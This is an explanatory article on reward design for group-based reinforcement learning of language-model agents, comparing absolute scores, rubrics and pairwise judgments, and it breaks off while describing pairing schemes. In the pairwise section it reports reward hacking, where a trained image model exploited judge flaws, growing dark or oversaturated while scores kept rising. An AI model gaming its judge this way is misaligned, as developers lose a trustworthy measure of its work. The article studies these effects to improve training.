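# Scoring, comparing and ranking several attempts at one agent task: how the rating format shapes the reward in group-based reinforcement learning

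## How several attempts at one task become a training signal

Reinforcement learning trains a language model using rewards (numbers that grade behaviour) instead of worked examples. In group-based reinforcement learning, the model tries the same task several times, and the training algorithm makes the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the default for language models. The method became known for its use in mathematics and programming, where software can check the answer. Researchers have since applied it to agents, which are language models that work through a task in many steps by searching the web, running code or calling other programs. Much of what agents do can't be checked by software, so a person or another language model must rate the attempts, and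 the ratings become the rewards.

A rater can score each attempt alone, say which of two is better, rank the whole group, or compare different continuations of the same beginning. The choice of format affects how reliable the rewards are, how much work they take to produce and, in some cases, what the model learns.

### What an attempt contains

An attempt (also called a "trajectory" or "rollout" in the literature) is one complete run at a task. *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes it as repeated rounds of reasoning, a tool call and the environment's reply, ending in a final answer. Suppose the task is to plan three days in Lisbon on a budget of 900 euros for a family of four, one of whom uses a wheelchair. The agent works out which districts are flat, searches for hotels, reads the results, looks up travel times, finds that a museum closes on Mondays, and after perhaps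 thirty steps writes an itinerary. The family would see only the itinerary, but a rater may have good reason to read the earlier steps too, since an itinerary full of plausible opening hours that the agent never looked up is worse than it appears.

Some tasks can be scored without a rater. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, trained a model on problems with known answers and rewarded it by fixed rules, chiefly for a correct final answer. Its accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. They attribute the potential of this kind of training to hard questions, enough computing power and "a reliable verifier". Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, say such verifiers are usually unit tests for code and stored solutions for mathematics.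 The method can't be used for tasks where nobody can write the test or supply the solution.

The Lisbon trip is mostly in that position. A program can check whether the prices add up to more than 900 euros, but not whether two museums before lunch is too much for a child or whether a better hotel is worth a longer tram ride. Zhang and colleagues argue that travel plans and industry analyses rarely have a single correct solution, and that their quality depends on trade-offs among sound reasoning, personal constraints and practical usefulness. The same is true of research reports, where software can confirm that a cited page exists, but whether the report found what mattered is a matter of judgment.

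Raters can be useful even when a test exists, because a pass/fail test leaves many attempts tied. For agents that fix software, *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) keeps the test and adds pairwise comparisons among the attempts that passed and, separately, among those that failed. A failed attempt that searched the right part of the code and made a plausible edit then scores higher than one that did neither.

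### Why the policy tries the same task several times

The model being trained is called the policy. It picks each word, and therefore each action, partly at random, so two runs at the same task come out differently. Suppose one run at the Lisbon task earns a reward of 0.7. Training should make that behaviour more likely if the policy usually earns 0.3 on this task, but not if it usually earns 0.9. A reward is therefore hard to interpret without a baseline, an estimate of what the policy usually earns on the same task.

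An older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), gets its baseline from a second network, the critic, which learns to predict rewards. This takes a lot of memory, and *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) counts up to four models that PPO typically has to load at once. The paper advocates sampling several attempts at one task and using each attempt's reward as part of the baseline for the others, which removes the need for a critic. This consistently beat PPO in experiments on summarisation and dialogue, though these tested single replies rather than thirty-step runs. The method also requires extra sampling, which is a greater burden when every sample involves dozens of tool calls.

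It may seem suspicious that one can subtract a baseline from the rewards and still be improving the same thing. The reason is a short piece of algebra. Write $\pi(\tau)$ for the probability that the policy produces attempt $\tau$. The learner moves the policy's parameters in the direction $\nabla \log \pi(\tau)$, which makes $\tau$ more likely, multiplied by the reward. If it subtracts some number $b$ that does not depend on $\tau$, the average effect of the subtraction is

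$$\mathbb{E}\left[b\,\nabla \log \pi(\tau)\right] = b\sum_\tau \nabla \pi(\tau) = b\,\nabla 1 = 0,$$

because the probabilities always sum to one. The baseline changes how noisy the update is and leaves its average direction alone. The argument needs $b$ to be independent of $\tau$, and it fails, as Gao and colleagues prove, when an attempt's reward itself depends on its rivals.

### From rewards to advantages

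The signed weight that an attempt receives in the update is its advantage. Take a group of $K$ attempts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_K$ and mean $\bar r$. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, sets

$$A_i^{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The leave-one-out estimator that Ahmadian and colleagues use, RLOO, compares each attempt with the mean of the others:

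$$A_i^{\text{RLOO}} = r_i - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq i} r_j.$$

A third version, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO done right"), keeps GRPO's numerator and drops the division:

$$A_i^{\text{Dr}} = r_i - \bar r.$$

RLOO and Dr. GRPO are nearly the same. Multiplying the Dr. GRPO advantage by $K/(K-1)$ gives exactly the RLOO advantage, and changing the learning rate can compensate for this constant factor.

Suppose the policy makes four attempts at the Lisbon trip and we know their true qualities: 0.9 for A, 0.8 for B, 0.7 for C and 0.2 for D. A, B and C are decent plans, but D books a hotel with no lift. The mean is 0.65 and the standard deviation is about 0.27.

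| Attempt | True quality | GRPO | RLOO | Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.93 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| D | 0.2 | −1.67 | −0.60 | −0.45 |

(The GRPO column divides by $K$ inside the standard deviation. Some implementations divide by $K-1$, which would give 0.80, 0.48, 0.16 and −1.45. *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention among the things that affect the estimate.)

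The update strongly discourages what D did, moderately encourages what A and B did, and has little effect on C. GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so the update discourages a sensible hotel search early in D as much as the bad booking that followed it.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues for dropping the standard deviation because dividing by it creates what the paper calls a difficulty bias. Suppose eight attempts at a task are graded pass or fail. If four pass, the standard deviation is 0.5 and the division doubles every centred reward. If seven pass, it is about 0.33 and the division triples them. Tasks that are almost always or almost never solved thus get extra weight that the objective doesn't call for. The paper also removes a second normalisation, by response length, because it weakens the penalty on long wrong answers.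 In its mathematics experiments, wrong answers became substantially shorter. However, the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that without dividing by the standard deviation, a hard question with only a few correct answers counts for less, and those rare successes may be just what the policy should learn from.

### Only differences within the group matter

All three formulas discard the overall level of the rewards. One can see this by rewriting the numerator, as Lee, Noh and colleagues (2026), in *Range-GRPO*, do:

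$$r_i - \bar r = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j \neq i}(r_i - r_j).$$

An attempt's centred reward is the sum of its differences from the other attempts, divided by the group size. For attempt A, the differences of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 sum to 1.0, and dividing by four gives the 0.25 in the table. A harsh rater who took 0.2 off every plan's score would produce the same advantages. A timid rater who halved every gap would also leave GRPO's advantages unchanged, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation and so keeps only the proportions between the differences. Dr. GRPO and RLOO also keep the size of the differences, so the timid rater would halve their advantages.

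An attempt's advantage therefore depends on the other attempts in its group. If a plan of quality 0.75 replaces D and the other three plans stay the same, C's GRPO advantage falls from 0.19 to about −1.18, because C is now the worst of the four and their qualities are close together.

When all four rewards are equal, the numerators are zero and so, by convention, are the advantages, which gives the policy no training signal. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) stresses that this holds however many of the attempts were wrong. Four terrible plans that all score 0.1 have the same effect as four excellent ones that all score 0.9. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calls such groups silent, and DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO, removes them from training. If a rater can't tell four long runs apart, the computation used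 to produce them is wasted.

### Four ways to rate the four plans

In absolute scoring, the rater gives each attempt a number on its own. It reads plan A and writes 0.9, then reads B with no memory of A, and does the same for C and D. In a pairwise comparison, the rater sees two attempts side by side. Four plans make six pairs, and if the rater gets them all right, the win rates (the share of its comparisons that each attempt wins) are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. In a group ranking, the rater sees all four plans at once and either puts them in order (A, B, C, D) or scores them jointly. A branch-point comparison applies when attempts share a beginning. If all four plans have the same first ten steps and split at the choice of hotel, the rater compares only what came after the split.

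Researchers have used all of these as rewards. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) trains on long-form writing with a single overall score per attempt, with scores based on a rubric (a list of separate criteria), and with win rates over all pairs, so their results can be compared. *EvoRS* (2026) catalogues ranking judges, which take a set of candidates at once and return an order or the best few. *Progressive Agent Skill Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a branching design in which the policy proposes edits to an agent's written instructions, and a verifier compares a run under each edited version with a control run from the same starting state.

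A rating format can combine pairwise comparison with absolute scoring. In *ArenaRL*, the judge (a language model that rates attempts) reads two attempts together and then writes a separate score for each, which is closer to absolute scoring. What the rater sees and what it reports are separate choices, and some of the disagreement in this literature comes from changing both at once.

### Three yardsticks

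Ratings are consistent if they don't contradict one another. One can test this by giving the same plans to the same rater again, or to a different rater, and seeing whether the answers change. Pairwise comparisons can also be checked for cycles. A rater who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has given three answers that no ordering can satisfy. A single set of scores cannot contain a cycle, because numbers can always be put in order. This doesn't make scores more trustworthy, since even random scores contain no cycles.

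The effort per label is measured in minutes for people. For a judge, it is measured in both judge calls (single queries to the model) and tokens read, and reducing one doesn't necessarily reduce the other. One call that ranks all four Lisbon plans replaces four calls that score them singly, but the judge still has to read four whole plans. When each attempt runs to thirty steps of tool output, the amount of reading may well matter more than the number of calls.

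Statistical efficiency is how close the advantages computed from the ratings come to those in the table, for a given amount of rating effort. A simple measure is the mean squared error over the group, which can distinguish between raters who are equally consistent. For example, if one rater swaps the scores of plans B and C and another swaps those of C and D, each still orders five of the six pairs correctly. Yet the mean squared error of the GRPO advantages is about 0.07 for the first rater and about 1.72 for the second. The second rater's scores would train the learner to avoid C, a decent plan, and mildly encourage D, the one with the hotel without a lift.

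### Should the rater give only relative judgments?

Absolute scoring requires a rater to hold a fixed standard across thousands of attempts, but the algorithm then subtracts out the level of the scores. This is one argument for asking raters directly which plan is better.

Zhang and colleagues point out that as the policy improves, its attempts become more alike, and a judge that scores them singly puts them all in a narrow band, say 0.8 to 0.9. In their example, scoring the same attempts repeatedly produced noise about as large as the real spread within the group. GRPO amplifies this noise when it divides by the group's standard deviation. Four plans with scores of 0.82, 0.81, 0.80 and 0.79 get advantages of about 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, so a change of 0.01 in one score can determine whether training encourages or discourages a plan. *QUEST* (2026), which trains agents to write research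 reports, had a more obvious form of the same problem. Its judge marked each criterion as not satisfied, partially satisfied or satisfied, and about half of the resulting scores were roughly 1.

But the conclusion doesn't follow from the algebra, because subtracting scores also gives the differences. The four scores in the Lisbon group give the sizes of all six gaps. Bare verdicts that A beat B and that C beat D don't show that the second gap is five times the first. A ranking alone also omits the sizes of the gaps, so any advantage computed from ranks has to assume a spacing between them by convention.

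Relative judgments can also fail to separate the attempts in a group. After its trouble with scores, *QUEST* had the judge compare each report with one written by a stronger teacher model. The policy's early reports lost nearly every time, and the rewards fell towards zero. When all four attempts in a group lose to the same opponent, they give no training signal, just as when all four score 1. *QUEST* kept pairwise comparison in the end, but in a different design. This seems reasonable to me, because I think the problem was the choice of opponent and the four attempts could have been compared with each other.

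The argument for relative judgments lacks a premise about raters, which no property of GRPO can establish. For the argument to hold, people and judges must be more accurate about the difference between two attempts when they see both than when they score each alone and someone else subtracts the scores. The gain in accuracy must also be large enough to justify the extra reading.

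## Scoring each attempt on its own

Absolute scoring needs eight judgments for a group of eight attempts, whereas comparing every pair would need 28. Its other advantages come from the judge seeing one attempt at a time.

Plan A's score doesn't depend on the other plans the policy produced. If a better plan replaces D in the Lisbon group, A's advantage changes but its score stays at 0.9. A scale also lets the judge give equally good plans the same score. A judge that must rank four equally good plans without ties has to invent differences between them, and if training turns those ranks into evenly spaced rewards, GRPO gives the plans advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34.

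Scores can also show when a whole group failed or succeeded. GRPO discards this information when it computes advantages, but a training pipeline can use it beforehand. *Nautile-370M* (2026), which trains a small reasoning model, treats a task as already mastered and skips the group when every attempt gets an overall score above 90 out of 100. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) spreads out closely clustered scores within each group but keeps the group on the same side of a pass threshold. Without that restriction, the best of several failed attempts could get full credit.

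Finally, a developer can store A's score and reuse it when A appears in another group, when choosing examples for supervised training, or when checking whether the policy is improving. The verdict that A beat B is much less useful once B is gone. Reusing scores requires the same judge and instructions throughout, since a strict judge may give 0.7 to an attempt that a lenient one scored 0.9.

### How the judge arrives at a number

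The simplest method is a single overall grade. The judge receives the task, the attempt and a description of the scale, perhaps writes some reasoning, and then writes a number. *Nautile-370M* combines an overall grade out of 100 with three grades out of 5, for reasoning, for the answer and for following instructions. The three grades are weighted 0.30, 0.55 and 0.15, and their weighted average makes up half of the reward. For an attempt graded 4, 5 and 3, that average is 4.4 out of 5, or 0.88. If its overall grade is 82, its reward is the average of 0.88 and 0.82, or 0.85.

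A rubric replaces the overall impression with a list of yes/no questions. Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Voices, One Reward*, give each item a weight of 3 for a core need, 2 for a significant issue or 1 for polish. If $s_k$ is 1 when the attempt satisfies item $k$ and 0 when it doesn't, the score is

$$S = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}.$$

A rubric for the Lisbon trip might look like this:

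| Item | Weight | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The trip costs at most 900 euros | 3 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| The hotel and sights are step-free | 3 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| The agent looked up the opening hours | 2 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| The days are manageable for a child | 2 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| The plan gives tram times | 1 | no | yes | no | yes |
| Score | | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

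The scores for A, B and C are close to their true qualities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. D also gets 0.73, although its true quality is 0.2, because it loses no more for the missing lift (three points) than C loses for two smaller faults. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) points out that points totals can't distinguish different patterns of verdicts with the same sum. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) objects that a weighted sum treats the rubric as an unordered checklist. D earns a point for tram times from a hotel that the family can't use, and a better scoring rule would make that point depend on the step-free item.

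The number of judge calls depends on whether the judge scores the rubric items separately or together. Fu and colleagues generate a rubric once per task, store it, and then make one call per item for each attempt. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) also uses one call per item. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, put all the items for an attempt into one call. Scoring four Lisbon plans on five items could therefore take twenty calls or four, so "K judgments for K attempts" doesn't always mean K calls.

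The quality of a rubric also depends on its items. Fu and colleagues describe a request to analyse the investment strategy and history of every company on the NASDAQ stock exchange. A rubric written from a single point of view rewarded answers for listing all the companies, which no single answer could sensibly do. In their method, a model writes items in five roles, including a user, a domain expert and an educator. The resulting rubric rewarded answers for acknowledging that the request was impractical and setting a narrower scope.

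A third way to produce a score makes use of the judge's uncertainty. Before a language model writes a grade, it assigns a probability to each possible grade, and normally only the most likely one appears in the output. Suppose a judge using a nine-point scale assigns these probabilities to plans B and C:

| Plan | Grade 7 | Grade 8 | Grade 9 | Most likely grade | Mean grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
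| B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 8 | 8.3 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 8 | 7.7 |

The most likely grades tie, but B has the higher mean. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared using the most likely grade with using the mean, across four judges and two collections of replies with human preference labels. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. When GPT-4o scored replies singly, its most likely grades tied on 17% of pairs in one collection. On those pairs, the means were 72% accurate, counting any remaining tie as half right, compared with 50% for guessing.

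Wang and colleagues also found that asking the judge to reason before grading often made the scores less accurate. Reasoning commits the judge to one line of argument, so its probabilities bunch around one grade and the mean adds less information. Removing the reasoning step raised the mean's accuracy for a small Llama judge from 72.7% to 79.3%. These experiments tested whether the judge picked the better of two replies and didn't train a policy on the scores. An attempt with thirty steps of tool use may well be harder to grade without reasoning.

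### Training a scorer from comparisons

People often find it easier to say which of two replies is better than to give each a number. A developer can collect these comparisons and use them to train a model that gives absolute scores, so the policy doesn't have to be rewarded with comparisons too.

The standard way to do so is the Bradley–Terry model, which turns a gap between two scores into a probability of winning. If the reply that people chose has score $s_c$ and the rejected one has score $s_r$, the model's probability that people would prefer the chosen reply is

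$$P(\text{chosen beats rejected}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_c-s_r)}}.$$

Training adjusts the scores to make the preferences people expressed more probable. After training, the scorer can rate each reply on its own.

*IRPM* (intergroup relative preference modeling; Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026) extends this method to judges that write a critique before the score. The judge critiques and scores each reply in a pair several times, without seeing the two together. Suppose it gives the chosen reply 7, 8, 6 and 8, which average 7.25, and the rejected one 5, 7, 6 and 6, which average 6. In the simplest version of the best-performing variant, a score for the chosen reply gets a reward of +1 if it exceeds the rejected reply's average, and −1 otherwise. Training therefore makes the critiques that led to 7, 8 and 8 more likely, and the one that led to 6 less likely. A score for the rejected reply gets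 +1 if it is below the chosen reply's average, and −1 otherwise. All four are below it, so they all get +1, and a group with equal rewards provides no training signal.

Song and colleagues also tried using the Bradley–Terry probability itself as the reward, but training collapsed. They attribute this to the judge being rewarded for widening gaps between replies it had already ordered correctly. The version that compares each score with an average requires only the correct order, with a larger margin where people's preferences were strong.

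They trained several kinds of judge from the same base model on the same 21,000 preference pairs. Averaged over two benchmarks, a judge that sees both replies was 77.7% accurate, IRPM 77.1%, and an ordinary Bradley–Terry scorer 71.6%. Training on comparisons thus produced an absolute scorer almost as accurate as a pairwise judge. They then used IRPM to train a 7-billion-parameter policy, whose accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, rose from 47.9% to 54.0%. For a group of eight, IRPM made eight evaluations, while one of the pairwise judges it was tested against made 32 comparisons. However, MMLU-Pro is multiple-choice, and a judge that scores such answers well may not score travel plans well.

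Training a scorer this way also weakens the case for absolute scores. Adding 2 to every Lisbon plan's score leaves the Bradley–Terry probabilities unchanged, so the comparisons determine the gaps between the scores but not their overall level. Song and colleagues say their training encourages consistent ranking of replies to the same prompt. A 7 for a Lisbon plan may therefore mean something different from a 7 for an Oslo plan, and a developer who wants to detect groups in which every attempt failed would need to check the scorer against known failures.

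### When the scores crowd together

The main objection to absolute scoring is that similar attempts get scores that are close together, which Zhang and colleagues call discriminative collapse. Their evidence comes from a group of attempts at a single query during training. In one round of scoring, the scores varied across the group about as much as each attempt's score varied when the judge scored it repeatedly.

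This result is worse for absolute scoring than it may sound. The variation in a single round of scores already includes the judge's errors. If those errors are independent of quality, the variances add:

$$\sigma_{\text{observed}}^2 = \sigma_{\text{quality}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{noise}}^2.$$

If the observed spread is about as large as the noise, there may be little real spread. But one query can't show how common the problem is, or whether a different judge or a better rubric would have separated those attempts.

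To see what such noise does to training, suppose the policy has improved and now produces four good Lisbon plans with true qualities of 0.86, 0.85, 0.84 and 0.83. Their standard deviation is about 0.011, and suppose the judge's typical error is just as large. This is a milder case than one where the noise equals the *observed* spread. Two rounds of scoring might give:

| Plan | True quality | Correct advantage | Round 1 score | Round 1 advantage | Round 2 score | Round 2 advantage |
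|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.86 | 1.34 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.86 | 1.51 | 0.84 | −1.73 |
| C | 0.84 | −0.45 | 0.84 | −0.90 | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| D | 0.83 | −1.34 | 0.84 | −0.90 | 0.85 | 0.58 |

No score is off by more than 0.02, but training strongly encourages B, the second-best plan, in the first round and discourages it even more strongly in the second. The second round also encourages D as much as A. The same round 2 errors would have little effect in the original Lisbon group, where D was much worse than the rest. The advantages there would be 0.92, 0.53, 0.22 and −1.68, all within 0.04 of the correct values. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so an error of 0.01 changes an advantage by roughly 0.04 when the standard deviation is 0.27 and by roughly 0.9 when it is 0.011.

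Round 2 is an unlucky draw, and noise of this size doesn't erase the signal. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) analyses the chance that an attempt's advantage has the correct sign in terms of the ratio between real differences and judge error. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $s$, an attempt whose true quality lies a distance $d$ from the mean of its group gets the correct sign with probability

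$$\Phi\left(\frac{d}{s\sqrt{1-1/K}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the four good plans, this is about 94% for A and D and 70% for B and C. Training on many such groups would still move the policy in the right direction on average, but slowly.

Dividing by the standard deviation gives a group whose scores differ mostly because of noise about as much influence as a group with a clear failure, though it never changes the sign of an advantage. Converting ranks to evenly spaced rewards has the same effect, so a relative format avoids this problem only if the judge makes fewer errors when comparing attempts than when scoring each one on its own.

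An error in one attempt's score also changes the advantages of the others. If the judge scores A, B and C correctly but wrongly gives D 0.86, B's advantage changes from 0.45 to −0.30. *SetGRPO* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) scored fixed groups of replies twice with the same judge and found these linked shifts in practice. Sometimes the two sets of scores produced updates in opposing directions.

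### Getting a cleaner signal from scores

One remedy is to score each attempt several times and average the results. Averaging four independent scores halves the noise, which would raise B's chance of getting the correct sign from 70% to about 85%. When Song and colleagues averaged eight scores from their largest judge, its accuracy over four benchmarks rose from 77.2% to 81.4%, and ties fell from 8.2% to 0.47%. In training, averaging four scores per answer brought the policy to 56.6% on MMLU-Pro instead of 54.0%. But repetition can't correct a stable bias, such as a judge's tendency to give long plans higher scores.

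Finer rubrics might reduce noise within a single reading. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) argues that a rubric allows more levels of partial credit, and that independent errors on its items partly cancel. With equal weights, the average of ten items would have a tenth of the error variance of one item. But the errors may not be independent, because a judge impressed by a plan's confident tone may be too generous on most items at once. Extra items also don't help if every attempt passes them. All four Lisbon plans meet the budget, so that item raises their scores equally and doesn't help rank them. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves more generally that a judge score that is constant within a group adds nothing to the ranking.

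Fu and colleagues tested broader rubrics in training, and their five-role rubrics beat the best single-role ones by 1.7 points on one benchmark of open-ended tasks and 3.4 on another. The gain could come from covering more of what matters, less noise, or both.

Another approach is to normalise the parts of a reward before adding them. GRPO adds the parts and then normalises the total. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) normalises each part within the group, adds the results, and then rescales them across the whole batch of tasks. Suppose two attempts each face two yes/no tests, and the first attempt fails both. If the second passes one test, the totals are 0 and 1. If it passes both, they are 0 and 2. GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 in both cases, using the standard deviation that divides by $K-1$. Before the final rescaling, GDPO gives −0.71 and 0.71 in the first case and −1.41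 and 1.41 in the second, so passing both tests counts for more than passing one.

This method would give C and D different scores on the items of the Lisbon rubric, although their totals were the same. With the rubric's weights, C gets −1.58 and D gets −1.89 before the final rescaling, which puts D narrowly last. But if every item counted equally, D would get 0.42, the same as B, because D would lose no more for the missing lift than B loses for days that are too tiring for a child.

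Normalising each item separately also limits how much noise is amplified. In a group of eight, a yes/no item on which the attempts differ always has a standard deviation between 0.33 and 0.5, so dividing by it multiplies differences by two to three. The standard deviation of a rubric total can be far smaller, so dividing by it can magnify differences much more. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar contrast for models that recommend films, where the reward for a film can be the share of people who suggested it. Dividing by the group's standard deviation can then give a film suggested by one person in forty as much influence as a film suggested by everyone. A judge's mistake on a yes/no item can still have a large effect. If all eight attempts deserve a pass and the judge wrongly fails one, that attempt gets −2.65 on the item.

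Liu and colleagues found that GDPO beat GRPO overall in tool use, mathematics and programming, but software computed all of their rewards. Xia and colleagues tested a similar method with a language model as judge. They grouped rubric items into broader dimensions, such as factual reliability and communication style, normalised the scores for each dimension within the group of attempts, and averaged the dimensions equally. They were concerned that training on the total let the policy neglect qualities that few items covered. In chat training, the total kept rising while scores for conciseness fell. Compared with GRPO on the plain total, their method raised average late-training results by 5.1 points on a chat benchmark, 3.6 and 9.0 on two science benchmarks, and 1.9 on a medical one. This supports normalising judged scores separately, at least for single replies from a 4-billion-parameter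 policy, but the gains may come more from balancing the dimensions than from reducing noise.

The simplest change is to stop dividing by the standard deviation. Dr. GRPO would give B an advantage of −0.0075 in round 2, compared with −0.45 for the plan without a lift in the original group, so the crowded group would hardly affect the update. The change doesn't make scores within the crowded group more accurate, and it helps less when most groups are crowded, since few clear groups remain to dominate the update.

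*Nautile-370M* trains on judge scores this way, but the direct tests of dropping the division used rewards without a judge, and their results were discouraging. When Liu and colleagues dropped it while training a small model to call tools, 0% of the outputs had the correct format, compared with 76% under ordinary GRPO. In the film experiments, Li and colleagues tried dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which keeps advantages small in groups whose scores are close together. Dividing by each group's own standard deviation worked better for their 2-billion-parameter model.

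Huang and colleagues keep the division, but they weaken updates that a second scoring might reverse and leave out groups where that risk remains too high. They estimate the risk from how far the advantages tend to shift in groups that the judge has scored twice. Across ten benchmarks of open-ended tasks, their method had the highest average score among the training methods they compared, for both model families they tried.

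## Comparing attempts two at a time

Averaging, finer rubrics and gentler normalisation are all meant to recover a signal from scores that lie close together. Pairwise comparison instead changes the judge's task from scoring each attempt to comparing two at a time.

A judge can notice differences between two attempts that are easy to miss when reading each alone. Plans B and C are both competent, and a judge who read them separately might give each 0.8. Comparing them side by side, the judge can see that B's agent looked up the opening hours and C's didn't, while C's days are easier on a child. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, argue that when two candidates are close in quality, it is more reliable to say which is better than to give each a well-calibrated score. Zhang and colleagues cite work in decision theory for the same view. A judge's bias also matters less in a comparison,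 because a judge that is too strict about budgets will be too strict with both plans.

The argument also holds that GRPO needs nothing more, since it discards the overall level of the rewards. Wang and colleagues add that shrinking the advantages in a group whose scores are close together only slows the damage. A policy trained on absolute scores still learns to do whatever raises them, including things that score well only because the judge is flawed.

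### Turning verdicts into rewards

A verdict compares two attempts, but GRPO needs a reward for each one. The Bradley–Terry model, which developers also use to train scorers, relates the verdicts to a strength $\theta_i$ for each attempt $i$. Attempt $i$ beats attempt $j$ with probability $1/(1+\exp(-(\theta_i-\theta_j)))$, so the chance of winning is 50% when the strengths are equal, 73% with a lead of 1 and 88% with a lead of 2. The model allows for mistakes by the judge but assumes that the attempts have an underlying order, so it treats any cycle of verdicts as an error.

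The simplest reward is the win rate, $w_i$, the share of its comparisons that attempt $i$ wins. *Pref-GRPO* compares each attempt with all the others in its group, and GRPO then uses the win rate like any other reward. If the judge compares every pair once, counting wins puts the attempts in the same order as fitting Bradley–Terry strengths to the verdicts.

Comparing attempts two at a time loses some, but not all, of the information about the sizes of the gaps between them. Suppose the strengths of the four Lisbon plans are 9, 8, 7 and 2, ten times their true qualities. A judge that followed the Bradley–Terry model would sometimes prefer C to B but almost never D to B. Over many repetitions, the plans' average win rates would be 0.87, 0.67, 0.46 and 0.003. The table compares the GRPO advantages from these averages with those from a judge that never errs.

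| Attempt | Advantage from true quality | Judge that never errs | Bradley–Terry judge, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.93 | 1.34 | 1.15 |
| B | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| C | 0.19 | −0.45 | −0.12 |
| D | −1.67 | −1.34 | −1.55 |

The judge that never errs produces evenly spaced win rates, so training discourages C as strongly as it encourages B. The fallible judge does better on average because it errs more often when two plans are close. In a single round of six verdicts, however, every win rate is a multiple of one third, and the gaps between win rates may be very different from the true gaps between plans.

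Wang and colleagues tested win rates on a model that generates images from text, with eight images per request. They were concerned about reward hacking, in which a policy earns higher rewards by exploiting the judge's flaws. When they trained on absolute scores from one judge, the images became unnaturally dark while the scores kept rising. When they trained on scores from a second judge, the colours became oversaturated and quality collapsed after about 160 steps. They then used a judge that compared images directly, and trained on win rates over all pairs. On their own benchmark of how well images match requests, the model scored 61.3 before training, 63.6 after training on the better of the two sets of absolute scores, and 69.5 after training on win rates.

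The pairwise judge was a different model, so part of the gain may come from a better judge. Wang and colleagues partly separated the effect of the judge from that of using win rates by converting the original judge's absolute scores into win rates, counting the image with the higher score as the winner of each pair. This raised the benchmark score to 64.3, which accounts for only 0.7 of the 5.8 points gained, but it greatly reduced the drift towards dark images. They conclude that the relative objective is the key stabilising factor, which may be true of the drift. However, most of the benchmark gain came with the new judge, and the experiment can't show how much of that was due to seeing both images at once.

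They also count the wider spread of win rates as a benefit, since GRPO no longer divides by a tiny standard deviation. This argument is weak, because the conversion itself creates the spread. If a judge tossed a coin for each of the 28 pairs in a group of eight, the win rates would have a standard deviation of about 0.19, and GRPO would turn them into full-sized advantages. The conversion may instead help by limiting extreme advantages. In a group of eight, one outlying score can give an attempt an advantage of 2.65, while win rates from a consistent ranking never give more than 1.53.

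In another experiment, Wang and colleagues reversed a random 10% of the verdicts during training. The benchmark result fell from 69.5 to 67.9, still well above the result for absolute scores. Independent errors like these partly cancel when each image takes part in seven comparisons, but a consistent preference for brighter images would not.

### Choosing which pairs to compare

The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the group size, from 28 for eight attempts to 120 for sixteen. Pairing schemes reduce the number of comparisons by leaving some pairs out, and Zhang and colleagues tried five such schemes in *ArenaRL*.

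| Scheme | Comparisons for eight attempts | What it leaves unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 28 | Cycles, and the sizes of the gaps |
| One anchor | 7 | The order among the other seven attempts |
| Swiss rounds | 12 | Ties between attempts with equal records |
| Double elimination | 14 | The effect of a random first draw |
| Seeded single elimination | 14 | The order among attempts that lose in the same round |

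These counts are based on one judge call per pair. Judging each pair in both orders, to offset any order bias, doubles the number of calls.

The scheme that takes the least computation picks one attempt as the anchor and compares each of the others with it. In *ArenaRL*, the policy generates the anchor by always picking the most probable next token, and generates the other attempts by random sampling. A judge scores both attempts in each comparison. For a group of eight, the ranking uses the anchor's average score over its seven comparisons and the single score that each other attempt received.

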